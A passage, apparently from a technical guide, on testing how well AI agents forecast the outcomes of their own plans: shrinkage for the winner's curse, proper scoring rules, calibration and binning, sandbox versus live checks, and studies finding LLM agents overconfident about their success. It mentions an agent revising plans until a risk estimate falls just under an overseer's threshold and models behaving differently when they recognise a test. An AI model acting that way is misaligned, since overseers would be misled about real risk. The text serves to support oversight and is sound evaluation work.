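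The cure is to pull each estimate towards the base rate, and to pull harder when the estimates are noisy. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the plans' true success rates and *e* that of the estimation error. Then

corrected estimate = base rate + *h* × (estimate − base rate), where *h* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

When all ten plans are equally good, *s* and *h* are zero and every corrected estimate is 70%, the true rate. If the true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, *h* is one half. The winning estimate then averages about 92%, while the winner's true success rate and its corrected estimate both average 81%. The two averages match because, if both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is the average true success rate of all plans that receive a given estimate, and choosing a plan for its high estimate doesn't change that average.

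Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent proposes the same plan with a more realistic estimate. The ranking changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a familiar plan rated 82%, with *h* at 0.8, shrinks to about 80%, while an unfamiliar plan rated 88%, with *h* at 0.3, shrinks to 75% and now ranks below the familiar one.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models and tested shrinkage as a correction. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with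 16 questions, shrinkage cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6. Over whole runs, however, the more cautious rules they tried for accepting a rewrite, including one based on shrinkage, did not beat simply keeping the best version. These results support using shrinkage to correct the reported number, but give less reason to expect it to improve choices.

The correction also needs values for *s* and *e*, which have to come from a test. Averaging over all candidates would not reveal the problem, because the ten estimates are right on average. Sorting the candidates by stated probability would, since plans rated 85% would succeed only 70% of the time, but a random sample contains few plans rated that high.

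Selection can also lead the agent to unusual plans about which it has little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on its original data, yet predicts a nearly optimal result for an option that achieves nothing. The optimisation selects this option from a region where data are sparse and the model's error is large. The example is artificial, but it shows that good calibration on ordinary plans does not guarantee the same on the plans an agent picks.

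The shop should therefore let the agent search and choose as it would at work, and then score its preview of the plan it proposes. The shop can also run a few of the rejected candidates to see how much the choice inflates the estimates. The agent must not see the test outcomes while it chooses, or it could fit its choices to them.

Revising a rejected plan has the same effect. If the overseer rejects any plan with an outage risk above 0.05, and the agent keeps rewriting until the preview shows 0.04, that figure is the lowest of several noisy estimates and probably too low. The test should include these rounds of revision, and the shop should record how many there were.

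### Mixing easy and hard plans

A test made up of the right plans can still produce a score that overstates an agent's skill. The earlier agent states each half's true success rate, 0.95 for the thousand easy plans and 0.45 for the thousand hard ones. Its Brier score, or mean squared error, is 0.1475, which is 30% lower than the 0.21 it would get by always stating the overall base rate of 0.70. But the agent can't tell good plans from bad ones within each half, so an overseer who already knows that index rebuilds are easy and table splits are hard learns nothing from its predictions.

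Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show the same effect with two imaginary islands, one warm and one cold, where forecasting is impossible. Each day's forecast is a random draw from that island's usual weather. The forecasts have no skill when each island is scored separately, but they seem skilful when the islands are scored together against the average of both. They seem more skilful the more the two climates differ.

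They found a similar inflation in real forecasts of winter rain across the United States. Pooling all locations gave a score of about 0.415, on a scale where random forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1. Sorting the locations into six groups by how often it rained and averaging the groups' scores gave about 0.28.

Pooling can also hide a group for which the forecasts have no skill. In another of their island examples, the forecasts had no skill on one island and scored 0.53 on the other, where the event was much more common. The combined score was 0.50, because nearly all the correctly forecast events came from the second island. An agent that predicts outages well for risky migrations but has no skill for routine updates could get a similarly misleadingly high combined score.

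Comparing each forecast with the base rate for that type of plan solves this problem. In the shop's example, the reference forecast becomes 0.95 for easy plans and 0.45 for hard ones, and the agent's skill drops to zero. Even with this reference, a type with very uncertain outcomes weighs more heavily in the total, so the shop should also report each type's skill separately. Alternatively, Hamill and Juras suggest defining the event so that it is equally common in every group. For example, the shop could ask whether a plan will take longer than the median for its type. They also recommend checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero. The shop could do this by scoring an artificial agent that always states the base rate for the plan's type.

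### Dividing the test, and what it costs

It makes sense to group plans by type. It also makes sense to group them by reversibility, because a wrong preview does far more harm when nobody can undo the plan. Approval gates often sort actions by reversibility already, so the shop may want to rely on previews for one group and not the other.

The third is the horizon, or how far ahead the prediction reaches, in steps or in time. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step plan succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step plan only 37%. If a test mixes plans of both lengths, an agent would look skilful just by counting steps.

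Dividing the 2,000 plans by four types, two levels of reversibility and three horizons makes 24 groups of about 83 plans each. Over all the plans, the observed success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. In a group of 83 the margin is about 10 points, and the shop would need 48,000 plans to get it back to 2 points in every group. The 40 outages average fewer than two per group, far too few to judge a warning by, and rarer harms need much larger samples.

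Small groups also distort the reference forecast. If the shop calculates a group's base rate from the same 83 outcomes it uses for scoring, the reference fits those outcomes too well and the agent's skill looks too low. Hamill and Juras recommend calculating the base rate from separate data, or at least leaving out the cases being scored.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the plans one way at a time, so that each of the four types has about 500 plans, and to examine a combination only where a decision depends on it. The shop should fix these groups before it sees any results. Otherwise it might grant the agent freedom in whichever of the 24 groups has the best record, and the optimizer's curse would apply again. If all the groups were equally good, the one with the best record would look almost 10 points better than it was.

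The test sample doesn't have to include each group of plans in proportion to its share of the work. If irreversible plans make up 5% of the work, a random sample of 2,000 plans would include only about 100 of them. The shop could test 500 irreversible plans instead, and give their results a 5% weight when it calculates an overall figure.

A test can also measure less than its number of plans suggests. Twenty versions of the same index rebuild, run on similar tables, will tend to succeed or fail together. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies a standard formula for this effect to panels of judges. If any two of *k* judges have biases with correlation *ρ*, averaging their scores removes bias only as well as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

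The same formula works for plans. If the 2,000 plans come from 100 templates with 20 versions each, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information about the success rate as 300 independent plans. The margin of error grows from 2 percentage points to 5. With 1,000 templates and two versions of each, the 2,000 plans would carry as much information as about 1,540 independent plans. Testing many different plans is therefore better than testing many versions of a few, and the shop should calculate its margins of error from the templates.

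### Sandbox and live results

Running refused plans in a sandbox fills the gap in the log, but if approved plans run on the live system, predictions about the two groups are checked against different standards. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification and illustrate it with a test for broken elbows, in which patients try to straighten the arm. Patients who could not straighten it were to have an X-ray, and the rest were to get a telephone call about a week later. The published analysis treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 of the patients who could straighten the arm also had an X-ray, and de Groot and colleagues used their results to estimate what X-rays for everyone would have shown. They estimated that the chance that such a patient had no fracture was lower than the original study had reported, and below the 97% that doctors wanted.

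If the shop tests refused plans only in a sandbox without customers, the outages that the sandbox misses would all be among those plans, and the agent's warnings would look like false alarms. The best safeguard is to run a random share of the approved plans both live and in the sandbox. If 300 of these plans cause six outages live but only two in the sandbox, a sandbox run without an outage is weak evidence that a refused plan was safe. The shop should then report live and sandbox results separately, or improve the sandbox before relying on it.

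The comparison covers only plans that somebody was willing to run live, and the refused plans may fail in different ways. The shop can get some of the missing outcomes by running a small random sample of the refused plans that are easy to undo, at a quiet hour and with a fresh backup. It can test plans that might permanently destroy data only in the sandbox, which is imperfect even with realistic traffic because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

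## Measuring calibration, sharpness and skill

Once the shop has a prediction and an outcome for each of its 2,000 test plans, it can score the agent, but it has to score many predictions together. If a plan fails after the agent gave it a 0.90 chance of success, that doesn't show 0.90 was wrong, because one in ten such plans should fail. Bröcker and Smith (2006) write in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that usefully evaluating a single probability forecast is difficult, if not impossible.

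Suppose the agent used only three probabilities of success:

| Stated probability | Plans | Successes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 600 | 390 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. The points of a perfectly calibrated agent lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.90 lies below it, because the agent was overconfident about those plans, and the point for 0.60 lies above it. The overseer can read off what each stated number has meant in practice, such as 0.85 for a stated 0.90. The diagram doesn't measure overall accuracy, and even an agent that states 0.70 for every plan gets a single point on the diagonal. The shop should print the number of plans beside each point, since a point based on five plans means little.

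Machine-learning papers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of plans. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04 for the database agent and zero for the agent that always states 0.70.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures overall accuracy. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability for plan *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. For *N* plans,

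Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A plan that the agent rated 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The 2,000 penalties add up to 364, so the agent's score is 0.182. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Squaring the errors makes the score proper. Suppose the agent believes that a plan will succeed with probability *q* but states *p*. Its expected penalty is

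*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Stating its true belief therefore gives it the best expected score, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome or which outcomes the shop scores. Average absolute error doesn't reward honesty in this way. An agent that believes 0.70 expects an absolute error of 0.42 if it states 0.70, but only 0.30 if it states 1, so the shop would reward exaggeration. Bröcker and Smith find the same fault in a linear score for continuous quantities. They argue for proper scores even when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster, because an improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution that produced the outcomes.

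In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the plans by stated probability, so that *n*ₖ plans received the probability *p*ₖ and a share *o*ₖ of them succeeded. Let *ō* be the base rate. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*).

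For the database agent the calculation is:

| Stated probability | Share of plans | (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² | (*o*ₖ − 0.70)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Weighted sum | | reliability 0.002 | resolution 0.030 |

Uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210, and 0.002 − 0.030 + 0.210 gives 0.182 again. The reliability term is a penalty despite its name, so lower is better. The agent that always states 0.70 has reliability and resolution terms of zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.210.

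Uncertainty depends only on the plans, so Brier scores from different sets of plans are not comparable. Rare harms need other measures because their uncertainty is so low that almost any agent that states low probabilities gets a score that looks excellent. For outages, which have a base rate of 2%, uncertainty is only 0.0196.

Solar flare forecasts show how the split can reveal a difference that a test of calibration alone would miss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared several services' day-ahead flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Korean Space Weather Agency were almost equally well calibrated, with penalties of 0.006 and 0.007. But NOAA's resolution was 0.073 and the Korean agency's was 0.035, so NOAA had the better Brier score, 0.144 compared with 0.184.

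### Skill and the choice of reference

The Brier skill score compares the agent with a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (agent's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

If the reference forecast is 0.70 for every plan, the agent's skill is 1 − 0.182/0.210, or about 0.13, which means its squared error is about 13% lower than the reference's. A perfect agent would score 1, one that matches the reference would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. When the reference is the base rate, skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, where reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. An agent therefore has positive skill only if its resolution is larger than that penalty.

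A weak reference can make a poor agent look skilful. If the plans are again half easy and half hard, the reference that gives 0.95 for easy plans and 0.45 for hard ones scores 0.1475. The agent's skill drops from 0.13 to −0.23 against this reference, so the overseer would do better with a two-line table of those probabilities than with the agent. JWGFVR notes that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology, and suggests the long-term average or persistence, the assumption that the most recent observation will repeat. For the shop, persistence would mean predicting that each plan will end like the last one of its type. It makes sense to try several simple references and report skill against the strongest.

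### Confident errors and the order of plans

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it punishes confident errors much more heavily:

logarithmic score = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

Under the logarithmic rule, each penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The database agent scores 0.548, and the agent that always states 0.70 scores 0.611. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most when the stated probability is near 0 or 1. If a plan fails after the agent gave it a 0.99 chance of success, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.999, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. This difference matters to an overseer who treats a risk of one in a thousand very differently from a risk of one in a hundred.

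If an agent gives zero probability to something that then happens, its logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the average over the whole test. The Korean solar forecasts had an infinite logarithmic score, although they had a better Brier score than a method from Trinity College Dublin. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the rule makes such a forecast "an unforgivable sin". The shop can avoid the problem by rejecting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 in previews.

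The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well the agent ranks plans that succeed above plans that fail. The shop picks a threshold and counts every plan with a stated probability at or below it as a warning. At a threshold of 0.40, the warnings cover 240 of the 600 failures (a hit rate of 0.40) and 160 of the 1,400 successes (a false-alarm rate of 0.11). At 0.60, the rates are 0.75 and 0.39. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The agent's AUC is 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

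AUC depends only on the order in which the agent's probabilities rank its plans. If the agent divided every probability by 100, its AUC would still be 0.71, even though it would give its best plans less than a 1% chance of success.

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out | Database agent | 0.70 every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | What each stated probability has meant in practice | Overall accuracy | two of three points off the diagonal | one point, on the diagonal |
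| Brier score | Overall accuracy | How hard the plans were to predict | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Brier skill score | Improvement over a reference | Whether the reference was strong enough | 0.13 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score | Accuracy, with heavy penalties for confident errors | How hard the plans were to predict | 0.548 | 0.611 |
| AUC | Whether successes get higher probabilities than failures | Whether the probabilities are right | 0.71 | 0.50 |

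None of these measures includes what a mistake costs the shop, which determines how much the forecasts are worth to the overseer.

### Running times and other quantities

A preview also contains quantities, such as a running time of 25 to 70 minutes with probability 0.90. The simplest check is coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside their stated ranges. If the agent gives a 90% range for each of the 2,000 plans, about 1,800 running times should fall inside their ranges, with about 100 below and 100 above. But an agent could reach 90% coverage with useless ranges by stating "one second to one year" for nine plans out of ten and an absurdly short range for the tenth.

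The probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole forecast instead of one range. It requires the agent to give the probability *F*(*t*) that the plan will finish within *t* minutes, for any *t*. If the plan takes *x* minutes, its PIT value is *F*(*x*). For example, if the agent gave an 80% chance of finishing within an hour and the plan took exactly an hour, the PIT value is 0.80. When the forecasts are right, a tenth of the plans finish before the time that the agent gave a 10% chance, another tenth between the 10% and 20% times, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased.

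The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*t*) − 1(*x* ≤ *t*)]² d*t*,

where 1(*x* ≤ *t*) is 1 if the plan had finished by time *t* and 0 if not. This adds up the Brier penalties for every question of the form "Will it finish within *t* minutes?" An equivalent formula is E|*X* − *x*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|, where *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the agent gives equal chances to 30 and 50 minutes, and the plan takes 40. Each draw misses by 10 minutes, and two draws differ by 10 minutes on average, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5 minutes. A flat prediction of 30 minutes would score 10, its absolute error. The CRPS is proper, and the shop can read it in minutes.

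### Why calibration is not enough

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed how little a flat PIT histogram can prove. They simulated 10,000 cases. In each, the computer drew a number *μ* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance 1. In weather forecasting, *μ* would be everything that anyone could know about today's atmosphere. Four forecasters predicted the outcomes:

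- The ideal forecaster knew *μ* and stated the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored *μ* and always stated the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knew *μ*, but mixed the correct distribution half and half with one shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- "Hamill's forecaster", named after an example by Thomas Hamill, picked one of three faulty forecasts at random. One was too high by 0.5, one was too low by 0.5, and one was centred correctly but too wide.

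All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster was wrong every single time, but the two biased forecasts put too many outcomes at the ends of the histogram and the wide one put too many in the middle, so the faults almost cancelled. Coverage didn't separate the forecasters either:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% ranges | Average width of 90% ranges | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
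| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The widths do distinguish them, and rank them in the same order as the CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the rule follows from a short calculation. If an agent is calibrated, a share *p* of the plans that it rates *p* succeed, so its average squared error on those plans is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). This error is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A calibrated agent's Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all plans, so it depends only on how sharp the agent's probabilities are. That average also equals *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus the variance of the stated probabilities, so a calibrated agent's resolution is the variance of its forecasts. These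 results require calibration, since an agent that states 1 for every plan is as sharp as possible but has a Brier score of 0.30, worse than that of the agent that always states 0.70.

The rule is less secure for quantities. Gneiting and colleagues called it a conjecture and constructed forecasts that meet the condition for a flat histogram but have a smaller average variance than the true distributions. Picking the narrowest forecaster that passes the PIT check could therefore reward one that is too narrow. Ranking by a proper score such as the CRPS avoids this. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) restates the aim with resolution in place of sharpness. For any proper score, the most accurate forecasts jointly minimize miscalibration and maximize resolution.

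### What recalibration can repair

A shop that knows how often past predictions came true can recalibrate new ones before the overseer sees them. In the example, the shop replaces 0.90 with 0.85 and 0.60 with 0.65, the frequencies at which those predictions came true. If the same frequencies hold for new plans, the reliability penalty disappears, the Brier score falls from 0.182 to 0.180 and skill rises from 0.13 to 0.14.

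The gain can be much larger. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, but its Brier score there was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast, because its miscalibration (0.066) outweighed its resolution (0.044). Correcting the miscalibration would have lowered the score to 0.200, though that figure is optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same 86 days. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that such a fit is a legitimate way to diagnose forecasts, but that anyone who wants to use the correction has to evaluate it on independent data.

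Recalibration can't add information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides a forecaster's expected penalty into a part due to miscalibration, a part due to information the forecaster had but did not pass on, and a part due to uncertainty that would remain even if it had used everything available. The best possible recalibration removes only the first part. Recalibration therefore can't help the agent that always states 0.70, which has to examine each plan more closely.

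A strictly increasing adjustment also keeps the plans in the same order, so AUC stays at exactly 0.71. An adjustment that is not increasing can change the order. For example, if plans rated 0.60 had succeeded more often than plans rated 0.90, the shop could swap the two values. But no adjustment based on the stated probability alone can separate two plans that received the same number.

A table of corrections needs many plans for each probability. Platt scaling needs fewer because it fits a smooth curve with only two parameters, but the miscalibration that remains is hard to measure. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) combines the two methods by fitting a curve first and then averaging its values within bins. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the combined method had a fifth of the calibration error of a table with the same 100 bins.

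An organization that averages several models' predictions should recalibrate the average, even if each model is calibrated, because averaging generally doesn't preserve calibration.

### Bins that hide errors

Real agents may state probabilities such as 0.87 or 0.913, so few plans share exactly the same probability and the shop has to sort them into bins. Binning can hide errors. Suppose the shop uses one bin for everything above 0.5. The database agent's plans at 0.90 and 0.60 then share a bin, with an average forecast of 0.7875 and a success rate of 0.775. The overconfidence at 0.90 and the underconfidence at 0.60 nearly cancel. The ECE falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the reliability penalty falls to a sixteenth of its true value.

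Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling error, binning can understate miscalibration but never overstate it. They also showed that, for any set of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they tested an image-recognition model on 25,000 photographs, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

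In a small test, narrow bins can instead make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated, because chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40. On 2,000 plans its measured reliability penalty would average 0.0003, but on 100 plans it would average 0.006, three times the penalty of the miscalibrated database agent. Meteorologists developed a correction for this bias, and Kumar and colleagues found that it gave more accurate estimates.

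Small changes in the bins can also change a reliability diagram. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan therefore developed CORP, which chooses the bins automatically. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each distinct value as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, CORP merges the two, until the frequencies never fall. The only assumption is that a higher forecast doesn't mean a lower chance of the event. CORP also splits any proper score, including the logarithmic one, into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the database agent, the frequencies already rise from 0.40 to 0.65 to 0.85, so CORP merges nothing and gives the same miscalibration (0.002), discrimination (0.030) and uncertainty (0.210) as before.

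The shop could also avoid bins by restricting the agent to a fixed list of perhaps a dozen probabilities. The predictions would be a little less sharp, but the shop could record how often predictions at each probability came true.

### Margins of error

A skill score of 0.13 needs a margin of error, which the shop can estimate with the bootstrap. It draws 2,000 plans at random from its test, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If many plans are versions of the same template, the shop should draw whole templates rather than individual plans. For 2,000 independent plans, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.17, so the agent clearly has some skill against the base rate. If a test of 100 plans had given the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.29, and the agent might have no skill.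 JWGFVR warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples, especially for rare events.

The reliability diagram also needs to show how much variation to expect by chance. If each of those 1,000 plans had a 0.90 chance of success, the number of successes would fall between about 881 and 919 in 95% of tests. The agent had only 850, so its overconfidence is not just chance variation. CORP diagrams can show such ranges as a band around the diagonal.

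Medical researchers often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts forecasts into bins and checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are larger than chance would produce. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* that the result depends on the bins, and that in large samples the test rejects practically every model, including good ones. A pass doesn't establish good calibration either, since the test may have had too few cases to detect a fault. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) removes the dependence on bins by merging groups in the same way as CORP.

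An overseer instead needs evidence that the agent is calibrated closely enough. A method from Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues produces a band that contains the whole true calibration curve with, say, 95% confidence. If the band stays within 0.05 of the diagonal everywhere, the shop can conclude at that confidence level that no stated probability is off by more than 0.05. The method needs at least 5,000 cases to give usefully narrow bands, so 2,000 plans would not be enough.

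For smaller tests, a single estimate of calibration error with a confidence interval is more realistic. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reports valid intervals in simulations with as few as 100 cases. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid bins by sorting the cases by forecast and multiplying each case's error, *y* − *p*, by its neighbour's. If the agent is calibrated, the products average to zero. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative together, so their products are positive. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls far short only if the miscalibration changes erratically between nearby probabilities. They also explain that, without some such assumption, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate when forecasts can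 take any value in a range, however many cases it uses.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proposed a measure for people who act when a probability passes a threshold, as an overseer might when approving plans. Their cutoff calibration error finds the range of stated probabilities in which predicted and actual successes differ most, then divides that difference by the total number of plans. At a stated probability of 0.90, the database agent predicted 900 successes and had 850, so its error across all 2,000 plans is 50/2,000, or 0.025. Suppose the overseer approves every plan above some threshold, and the losses from wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a plan add up to 1. If 0.025 is the true error, no recalibration that preserves the order of the plans could reduce her average loss by more than 0.05, twice that error.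 *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that the shop could still estimate from a limited sample, and its guarantee covers any decision maker, including one who does not use a simple threshold.

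## How well agents predict their own success

Most agents that researchers have tested expect to succeed far more often than they do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose software repairs change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed.

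The second agent gave estimates at several points. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) without running it. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
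|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
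| Brier score after a bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

An agent that always answered "50%" would have a Brier score of 0.25, better than any score in the table. Even the best result, Claude's after a bug hunt, has a skill score of about −0.32 relative to always predicting the base rate.

For all three models, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did. The differences could be due to chance, since with 100 tasks the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it might not find the setting's exact internal name. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. This is discouraging for plan previews, because a patch that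 nobody has run is much like a plan, and an overseer would hope that an agent forecasts better after seeing the finished plan than when it knows only the task.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but most agents got no better at predicting which attempts would succeed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, well below its actual success rate. It fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 on attempts that failed, so an overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded. Gemini's predictions did improve, with its AUC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

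The bug hunt improved calibration for every model, but its effect on resolution varied. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, which added no information about which tasks had succeeded. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews gave an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But with so little resolution, the recalibrated estimates can't differ much from the base rate. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failures than on successes, so both may have gained some resolution, though neither gain was statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much per task. All the tasks involved coding, so the experiment can't show whether the same instruction would help with other kinds of plans.

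Asking several models didn't help either. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Learning from failure

An agent might predict its success better after seeing itself fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models paid contracts for short programming tasks. A model gained a dollar for each accepted contract it completed successfully and lost a dollar for each one it failed. Each model received nine contracts in a row and saw the results of those it accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

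Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUC did not improve, so it became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, despite failing half the time. The models' choices were broadly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests they acted on these estimates and lost money because the estimates were too high. All the contracts came from the same collection of Python tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the caution would carry over to other work.

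In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their success before each of 1,140 Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except in the Claude family, where they were less overconfident and ranked the tasks more accurately. The researchers had turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its forecast.

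They also had ten models work through 499 longer software repairs and give a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, though more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because a second agent judged the work in their study. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

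### When confidence becomes informative

Agents that search the web for answers judge their finished work much better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for a confidence score at every step as they worked on difficult research questions. The scores had an average AUC of 0.85 at the last step, but at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through. Confidence in finished work may have been more informative here than in Kaddour's study because a research agent can often see whether it has found a page that confirms its answer, while Kaddour's reviewers could not run the tests.

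Li and colleagues attribute the weak signal from early confidence scores to agents changing direction. On one set of questions about obscure facts, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. An early score therefore often applied to an approach that the agent later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend using the final score to decide whether to start again, but an overseer needs a forecast before the first step. Requiring a new preview whenever the plan changes would remove this source of error, although agents might still make poor forecasts about a plan that stays the same.

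### Newer models

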